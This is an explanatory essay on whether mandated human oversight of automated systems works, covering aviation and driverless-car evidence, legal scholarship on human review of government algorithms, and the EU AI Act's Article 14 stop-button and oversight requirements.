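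The three known 737 MAX flights with the sensor fault show that a recovery was possible and that Boeing could not count on one, but they therefore do not show that crews could handle the fault a third of the time. To find out how often people succeed, researchers need to know how often people had to act, which usually means recording normal operation or testing many crews in a simulator.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

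Some systems act when a person has failed to. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from the force of a tight turn. Older systems gave a warning, which cannot help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

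In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly told him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

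If Auto GCAS required the pilot's approval, it would fail in the cases where pilots need it most. It avoids most of the harm that an automatic system could do by overruling a competent pilot. Its designers put avoiding harm and not interfering with the mission ahead of preventing a crash, so it acts only at almost the last moment, when a pilot aware of the danger would normally have acted already. The pilot can also override it. Fitts and his colleagues recommended this arrangement, in which the machine monitors the person.

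The number of pilots saved by Auto GCAS leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. But the aircraft records each activation, so the system's rescues are much less likely to be missed than a pilot's own recoveries.

### Why Google abandoned the handover

Unlike Auto GCAS, which corrects the pilot, drivers of partly automated cars must correct the machine after long periods of doing nothing. Google tested this arrangement around 2012 and 2013 by letting employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways. The employees had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were recording them, but the videos showed people using their phones and putting on make-up, and one man fell asleep at motorway speed.

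John Krafcik, who later ran the project as chief executive of Waymo, described the footage to reporters in 2017 and said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google stopped developing features that required a handover and decided to build cars that needed no driver. In 2014 it showed a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

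Google did not publish an experiment with a comparison group, so its videos can't show how common such behaviour was or whether better monitoring would have prevented it. But the employees had strong reasons to behave well, and the Tempe operator later behaved in much the same way even though watching the road was her job. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, warns of the same problem in partly automated cars now on sale. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it notes that monotonous supervision can make people less attentive and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

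Without a handover, the car had to handle every situation within its limits by itself or stop safely. Such a car took much longer to build, and Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

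| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures count crashes regardless of fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal government, and the human benchmark from police records. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the driverless cars use, excluding freeways. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a busy centre has more crashes than a quiet suburb.

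Waymo adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not be accurate for every city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower, so the adjustment does not account for most of the difference.

Waymo accepts that no perfect comparison is possible with existing data. The company also analyses its own record, although it publishes enough for other researchers to check the results. The figures for serious crashes rest on small numbers, as they imply about three such crashes compared with an expected 58. Deaths are rarer still, at a little more than one per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so even 271 million miles is too few to measure a difference in deaths precisely.

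The IIHS independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in these crashes overall was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

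Insurance claims give another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. The reduction was still 90% against people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

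*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles. This method can include companies that do not publish their mileage, but it cannot measure how often their cars crash. The results fit earlier findings that Waymo's cars have especially few crashes at intersections.

Together these comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. They do not test whether the same cars would crash less often with a safety operator, which is the question raised by a rule requiring one. An operator would not be driving in the ordinary way, and would not be representative of human drivers overall, who include people who are drunk or exhausted.

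Companies run some automated cars with operators, but simply comparing these with their driverless cars could mislead. The IIHS counted 25 Waymo crashes during supervised operation and 64 during driverless operation, but companies do not have to report the miles they drive in either mode. Companies also use operators when a car is least proven, as Waymo did in July 2026 when it was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. A higher crash rate in that car wouldn't prove that the specialist had caused the crashes.

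An operator's intervention can cause a crash as well as prevent one. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In one, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, though the operator may well have prevented something worse. To find out whether operators help overall, a company would have to count both the crashes they prevent and those they cause, for example by simulating what the car would have done without each takeover.

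### Whether to require a safety operator

American politicians have debated mandatory operators since at least 2023, when California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained person in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, campaigned for both. In 2025 the debate extended to robotaxis when Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a study of autonomous vehicles and a human safety operator in each one. The Teamsters supported similar state legislation in Massachusetts. New York City allowed Waymo to begin tests that year on condition that a specialist sat behind the wheel.

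Unions argue that an operator would protect both the public and drivers' jobs. A person can follow a police officer's gestures, move a car out of a fire engine's way or help a passenger who falls ill. San Francisco's emergency services complained in 2023 that driverless cars had blocked their vehicles and entered emergency scenes.

A crash that October is the best evidence for the unions' safety argument. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, which is usually safe, but this dragged her about 20 feet and injured her further. An operator who had seen her go under the car would probably have kept it still.

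Companies reply that their cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, and that requiring an operator would effectively ban driverless services by removing their main economic advantage. Waymo also has remote staff who can advise a car in a confusing situation. Some disabled people have another reason to oppose such rules. Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo's service in Houston because it would give blind riders more independence and accept their guide dogs. A safety operator would not necessarily prevent this, but would make the service more expensive and might refuse blind passengers, as some human drivers have.

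Newsom objected mainly that California's regulators already had enough authority over heavy autonomous vehicles and could write detailed rules with advice from safety experts. Supporters of the bills did not trust regulators to protect the public or workers. City officials often want their own say over vehicles on their streets.

Waymo's record is good evidence against requiring a human operator in its existing robotaxis. It is much weaker evidence against requiring one in the trucks covered by California's bills. A loaded truck takes longer to stop, often travels on freeways, which Waymo's benchmark excludes, and may have nowhere safe to stop. One company's record also doesn't show that another company's software is safe, as the Cruise crash illustrates.

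The argument about jobs does not depend on crash rates, but legislators who want to preserve drivers' work should consider what kind of job it would be. The Tempe operator had to spend hours at a time watching a vehicle that seldom needed intervention, and she faced prosecution when she failed to do so.

If the purpose is safety, a regulator could require operators while a company tests a new vehicle or enters unfamiliar conditions, and remove the requirement once the company has shown that its cars are safe without them. The regulator would need better data to do this. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies did not publish their mileage. It concluded that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

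## Legal and policy research on mandated oversight

Legal scholars have long complained that lawmakers require human oversight without evidence that it works. They write mostly about software that governments use to decide who gets benefits, who stays in jail and which families to investigate. Most accept that human review often fails, but they disagree about whether lawmakers should restrict the software, redesign the review or remove the reviewer.

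### Green's survey of 41 policies

Crootof and her co-authors take their count of more than forty policies from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan. Green collected 41 documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of American software: risk scores for criminal defendants, and Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child neglect.

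Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does. Green objects that a person usually already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare, so these restrictions change nothing in many of the most controversial cases. Elsewhere, an agency may try to avoid the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer. Many of these laws also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision, but many don't know about this right or cannot afford to use it, and the decision may already have harmed them.

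Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal system is likely to have a high impact. Green argues, however, that people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. American judges can already disagree with risk scores, with the poor results described earlier. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. An algorithm can also change what a reviewer pays attention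 to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realising it. A judge could therefore overrule the score and still give risk too much weight.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The evidence supports him, but an unreliable reviewer can still be useful. If a system is usually wrong, a reviewer who catches a third of its errors may help a great deal. Green cites evidence that staff in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's mistakes. His counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of policy is, because ten of the fourteen documents that emphasise discretion concern the software he had picked out as controversial.

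### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Green also argues that a human oversight requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. His clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but it let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at scores that may not change any.

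Officials can also blame the reviewer for a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the detective.

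These cases show officials using human oversight to defend an algorithm, but not how often they would have abandoned one without that defence. The link between oversight and an algorithm's continued use is strongest in *Loomis*, because the court made the judge's discretion a condition of using the scores.

### Institutional oversight

Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm before using it, rather than reject all algorithms or let them run alone. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if tests have shown it to be accurate and fair and outsiders can inspect it. Higher-stakes decisions would require stronger proof.

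| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with the algorithm would have to test the two together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency could go ahead only if the tests suggested that the algorithm improved people's decisions and that people could oversee it as planned. It would then keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

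The agency would also have to publish its reasons and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments report on the technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report in public before deciding.

Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm, while the existing procedure would face no test. If caseworkers wrongly refuse benefits to one applicant in five and a program would wrongly refuse one in ten, each month the agency spends gathering evidence also harms people. Green notes that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige a government to keep the existing procedure, but someone still has to carry out an alternative reform. An elected council might also approve a popular system that treats a minority badly.

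### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to do a better job of combining people and algorithms, but take no position on which should decide. A lawmaker falls into the "MABA-MABA trap" mentioned earlier when she adds a flexible human to an inflexible algorithm and expects the strengths of both. The combination may instead have the weaknesses of both. A slow reviewer can delay fast software, a biased reviewer can make its results inconsistent, and the software can run too fast for the reviewer to use her judgement.

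One of their examples is the 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The captain had learned not to trust the ship's new navigation system and often ran it in a backup manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The text showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake. The captain's distrust helped cause the accident, although critics of automation bias would normally approve of distrusting a faulty machine. The Navy charged him with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

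Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might serve:

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or fit a decision to unusual circumstances | An officer who checks a facial recognition match |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge who explains a sentence |
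| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | An official who hears an applicant's side |
| Accountability | Take responsibility | A physician who makes the final decision |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer whose presence reassures the public |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader who must approve each automated trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A driver in a self-driving truck |
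| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser who enters a client's details |

They advise lawmakers to state which role the human should play, because each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must know how the system reached them, but need not be able to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power, which is one reason to require lawmakers to state the person's role. The right role also depends on the setting. A defendant who may go to prison has a claim to be heard by a human, a concern that does not arise when intercepting a missile.

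They also want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, as some American safety regulators already do. Under railway rules, designers of automatic train controls must limit how much information the operator has to process, warn her in good time and show her what the automation is doing and why. A display may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. Such a record would be useful for assumptions like Boeing's about how quickly pilots would respond. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them.

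Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regulation is expensive and comes from industries where failures can kill people. They call the examples successful but do not measure how many accidents the rules prevented. American nuclear regulators have 563 pages of guidelines on how operators interact with a plant's systems, and few governments would write that much about the computer interfaces that benefits staff use.

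### Moral crumple zones and impossible duties

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea of a moral crumple zone by examining several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. Crootof and colleagues distinguish this from a "liability sponge", which is anyone who absorbs legal and moral blame. A moral crumple zone also shields someone else by absorbing it, such as the system's designer or buyer. The destroyer's captain may have been a moral crumple zone. Someone can be partly at fault and still serve as one, as the Uber operator in Tempe probably did.

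A reviewer can have full formal authority to overrule a system and strong reasons not to use it. Many American states require doctors to consult a scoring program before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes the program says the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, even if she knows the program has mistaken a cancer patient for someone collecting drugs from several doctors.

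Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 commentary published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that a mandate can make the operator's position worse. Negligence law lets people claim compensation when someone harms them by failing to take reasonable care. To decide what was reasonable, American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

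B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns that no human eye can see. A doctor cannot check the result by looking harder, so B is practically infinite and the formula would not call her negligent. But if a law requires her to oversee the system effectively, she arguably breaks it just by using the system. Htin writes that a regulator who requires an impossible task is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Courts may then reason from hindsight that because harm occurred, the oversight must have been inadequate.

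Htin cites no judgment in which a court has reasoned this way about AI. Lawmakers can also avoid this problem by placing the duty on the companies that design and use the system, as the EU's AI Act largely does. Still, prosecutors charged the Tempe operator and not Uber, so it is reasonable to worry about who will be blamed in practice.

The formula can also mislead if a court assumes that review removes the whole risk. Suppose AI errors harm one patient in 1,000, at a cost of $200,000 each. The expected loss is $200 per patient, so a $50 review seems required if it prevents every error. But if reviewers catch only 10% of the errors and add none of their own, the review prevents just $20 of harm per patient. The relevant figure is how much the precaution lowers the risk, as in Herley's test for security advice. A court would need to know the catch rate to judge whether skipping the review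 was careless.

Htin proposes three legal duties. Organisations that use AI would have to design the work around human abilities and train staff for failures. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and the organisations using their systems would both have to monitor those systems and report failures. These duties would shift blame towards those best able to prevent harm. However, Htin would accept any widely recognised standard, so a developer might choose the least demanding one and concentrate on the paperwork.

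### Objections other than accuracy

A reviewer who lowers the error rate might still see private material, delay urgent help, apply the rules unevenly or act on prejudice.

The US National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of the material it collected because it reasoned that if only a computer sorted the material, there would be no "search" under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment. The agency in this example treated human review as the greater intrusion, though the example does not show a reviewer exposing anyone's secrets. Crootof and colleagues use it to show how an organisation can avoid regulation by keeping people out, so privacy can be an excuse for removing reviewers as well as a good reason.

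The clearest documented case of delay is the Notre-Dame fire, where a person had to confirm the alarm. A similar rule for medical emergencies could delay help even if the reviewer confirmed every alert.

As an example of uneven treatment, Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan. The judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. Mood could affect a human reviewer with the final say over software in the same way, though these judges were not reviewing software. Two children with identical records might then get different sentences because of a football result, which would be unfair even if sentences were right on average.

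Judges in Kentucky and Virginia treated Black defendants more harshly when reviewing algorithmic advice, which suggests that prejudice has affected real reviews. Algorithms can be biased too, so a comparison of decisions made with and without a judge has to include the algorithm's own bias.

The problems that human review can cause need different remedies. Auditing overrides may reveal prejudice or inconsistency. Delay is easier to avoid if the system can act immediately and a person reviews the action afterwards. Better training does little for privacy when the intrusion is a person seeing the material, so the organisation has to either limit what reviewers can see or stop using human reviewers.

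### Lobel's case for removing the human

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should sometimes require automation and forbid human intervention. She thinks lawmakers judge AI by its failures without holding people to the same standard. She would compare AI and people on performance, the number of people each can serve, how well each can explain a decision, how easily others can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Where AI does better, she argues, people should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it. She finds it irrational that the demand for a human grows with the stakes, since mistakes do the most harm when the stakes are high.

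Lobel's argument is strongest for routine decisions under clear rules. Many people with criminal records are legally entitled to have them cleared, but the process is difficult. Lobel cites the legal scholar Colleen Chien, who wants the state to clear eligible records automatically. Requiring an official to approve each one might bring back delays without much benefit.

Lobel also cites aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, although pilots are still on the loop because they remain on board and can take over. Even so, the rule takes a task away from pilots because the autopilot does it more precisely.

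Some of her evidence is weaker. She cites an official figure that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes, but this does not show how many of those crashes automated cars would avoid or how many new ones they would cause. Waymo's more recent crash record is much better evidence. She also cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved the work of child welfare caseworkers, which supports giving caseworkers the tools but not removing the caseworkers.

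In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned having a human in the loop. Lobel's proposal overlaps with Green's. Green accepts that a trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion, and that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Lobel wants evidence that the machine performs better before the law requires its use. They differ mainly over which decisions need discretion and what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Green would normally leave the decision with people, whereas Lobel emphasises the harm people may do in the meantime.

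### The case for keeping a person

Some reasons for human review would remain even if reviewers made more errors than the software. Someone who faces prison, dismissal or the loss of benefits may want to tell their side to a person who can understand it and change the decision. Crootof and colleagues say that a legal system is legitimate partly because people can learn what others say about them and answer it. An algorithm's designers have usually decided which facts count before the person's case begins. A father accused of neglect may have an explanation that fits none of the algorithm's categories, and somebody has to be able to decide that the usual rule should not apply to him. For this reason, Crootof and colleagues think it might be right to keep judges at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

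An appeal could provide a hearing, but as Green says of human intervention after a decision, the person must know about the right and ask for it, and the harm may already have happened. Where a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse, these limits are a strong argument for a hearing before the decision. That hearing requires a reviewer who listens, so the signatures of Cigna's doctors would not qualify.

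Accountability is another reason to require a human decision-maker. Courts have long experience of questioning officials, checking their reasons against the evidence and finding errors in their thinking, whereas even the developers of complex software may be unable to explain why it reached a particular result. An agency can blame the computer if nobody in particular made the decision, but this is harder if a named person had real authority over it. Elish's work is a warning against naming someone who lacks that authority. Green would hold the heads of the agency responsible as well, and a law could make both them and the named person answerable for the decision.

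Workers also have interests. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, because meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and how communities govern themselves. Workers' wages also buy much of what the economy produces. Lobel would deal with job losses separately, through retraining, taxation and social welfare, but a welfare payment does not replace the standing or purpose a job can give. Crootof and colleagues reply that saving doctors' jobs is not worthwhile if the doctors injure more patients. They want professions to admit when they are defending jobs, so that the public can weigh the benefit against the harm.

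Defenders of mandated oversight can also point out that much of the evidence against it comes from reviewers working in bad conditions. The performance of doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim doesn't show how well they could do with ten minutes and the patient's file. If the conditions caused the failure, lawmakers should try to improve them before giving up on human review.

### How to repair oversight

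Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so having somebody present is not enough. An organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. They judge how effective oversight is by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

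One recommendation is to use at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, real-time oversight means that a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many scans, so that developers can retrain a model that is getting worse. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering changes after patients complain. The three layers need different people, because a radiologist who sees one scan at a time may never notice a slow decline in the model's performance.

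For monitoring to work, the reviewer must have the right information, notice the important signs in it and interpret them correctly. The reviewer must then be able to act, and there must be an action that would help. These conditions help explain why a review failed. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors lacked information because they did not open patients' files. The Tempe operator missed signs she could have seen, and the car gave her almost no warning. Better training might have helped her, but it would not have given Cigna's doctors the missing information.

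Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials showed that the template could expose weaknesses in a plan, but did not measure whether it reduced harm. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, and do not settle what the law should require in such cases.

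### Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation meets an oversight rule. An auditor can use a checklist, which might cover whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but an organisation could pass even if its reviewers never caught an error. The auditor can instead watch reviewers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override those outputs correctly.

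Such tests require people who know how to run experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. The organisation may need to repeat the tests when the software or staff change, which could be hard for a small business. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer. For example, definitions of fairness conflict, so a reviewer could pass under one and fail under another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

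Planted errors are a practical way to measure a reviewer's catch rate. The tester takes mistakes that the system has made before, or realistic copies, and mixes them unmarked into the reviewer's normal work. Software blocks any planted error that she approves, so that it cannot affect a real person. Then

catch rate = planted errors she corrects / planted errors she sees

If she corrects 30 of the 50 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 370 planted errors.

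Planting errors too quickly would distort the result, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, adding 50 more raises the error rate from 2% to 6.7%. Adding only five per 1,000 cases raises it to about 2.5%, but the reviewer then has to handle 10,000 cases to see 50 planted errors. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the reviewer will seem better at catching errors than she is.

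The tester also needs the reviewer's false override rate. Independent experts can check a random sample of the system's outputs without knowing what she decided, then count how many of the correct ones she overturned. Suppose the rate is 5% and her catch rate is between 46% and 74%. By the break-even formula, she reduces errors only if the software's error rate is above a threshold that lies somewhere between 6.3% and 9.8%. If the software is wrong in 8% of cases, the organisation needs more data to tell whether she helps.

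The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors went unnoticed. If the reviewer correctly fixed 30 real errors over a year and catches 60% of them, there were probably about 50, and she missed about 20. The organisation can then give her more time or better information and run the test again to see whether she misses fewer.

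## How legislators have made human oversight conditional

Legislators who require human oversight usually attach conditions, for example that it must be proportionate or affordable. Someone then has to decide when a condition removes the requirement, and that decision needs checking too. Negotiators of the EU's AI Act considered and rejected an explicit exception for cases in which human intervention does harm.

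### The stop button in Article 14

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 14 of the proposal required providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people could oversee them effectively. An overseer had to be able to intervene or to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article didn't specify what should happen after someone pressed the button, so by itself it would have allowed one that cut the power to a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

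The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records the changes to the Commission's text that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. One of them, Amendment 319, required that stopping the system leave it in a safe state, except where "the human interference increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Either ground would have been enough, and the second was very broad. A stopped system does no work, so almost any interruption harms its performance. The amendment also left it unclear whether a provider could leave out the stop button or had to include one that overseers should sometimes not press.

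The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had kept the Commission's wording. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating table dated 24 November 2023, shows what the two sides did with the clause:

| Text | Stop button or similar procedure | Halt in a safe state | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
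| Commission, April 2021 | Yes | No | None |
| Council, December 2022 | Yes | No | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | If interference increases risk or harms performance |
| Draft agreement, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Final law, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None |

The last column of the negotiating table repeats the agreed clause and adds, without explanation, a sentence in quotation marks saying that human interference should not increase the risks or harm performance. That sentence appears in neither the final Article 14 nor recital 73, which explains the article. But the recital does call for ways to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which partly addresses the same concern.

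Parliament's published amendments give no reason for adding the exception, and the Council's table gives none for dropping it. The reasons for a smaller change are better documented. The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. A draft committee opinion from the European Parliament (2022) proposed "sufficiently understand", because people can monitor a system for signs of trouble without understanding every detail of it, and small companies might find full understanding impossible. The final law requires overseers to be able to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations.

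### The conditions that remain

The stop requirement remained conditional after legislators dropped the exception. The final article lists five things an overseer must be able to do: understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five. A provider can therefore still argue that a particular system should have no stop button, but it must base that argument on the system's risks and circumstances, not just on a loss of performance.

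Oversight as a whole must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The 2022 draft opinion had already proposed a similar condition. The condition is sensible, since a bank and a power station need different arrangements, but it does not specify how a system's autonomy should affect its oversight. A system that acts by itself may need closer supervision because nobody approves its actions, or it may act so fast that people can supervise it only before and after it runs.

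The provider builds oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, and identifies other measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could therefore break the law by assigning oversight to an untrained clerk, even if the provider had designed the system well.

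Article 14's provision on automation bias requires only that the provider supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much. Parliament had also wanted providers to ensure that overseers were specifically told about the risk, but the final law has no separate duty to do so. Awareness may achieve little anyway. In the European Commission's own experiment, professionals followed a biased AI as readily as others followed a fair one, despite a warning. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

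The strictest rule in the article covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Council added the word "separately", and Parliament added the requirements for competence, training and authority.

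Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If the two judge independently, only 16% of false matches get past both. If the second checker can see the first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure could be close to 40%. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each person independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject almost 10%. Recital 73 suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Such a log wouldn't show whether either person had looked at the faces.

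The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national legislators have declared it disproportionate in law. A police force cannot exempt itself. The Council wanted this exemption, and its presidency, the member state that led the negotiations, defended it and other exceptions for the police by arguing that the police and similar bodies had to be able to keep using AI for work it called "vital".

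That is a reason to let the police use AI, but it doesn't explain why a second check would prevent them from using it. Delay would be a better reason, since an officer may have only seconds before a suspect disappears into a crowd. But a law could let the officer stop the person immediately and require the second check before an arrest. The exemption can remove the check where a false match may do the most harm. A second check would have been more useful to the Detroit man whom police arrested after a false match than to a customer wrongly stopped at a casino door.

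### The Digital Omnibus and the delayed standards

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated version designed to mark passages that the Omnibus added or amended, marks none.

The Omnibus did postpone the article. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the act, which include credit scoring and recruitment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as toys and lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for the Annex I products.

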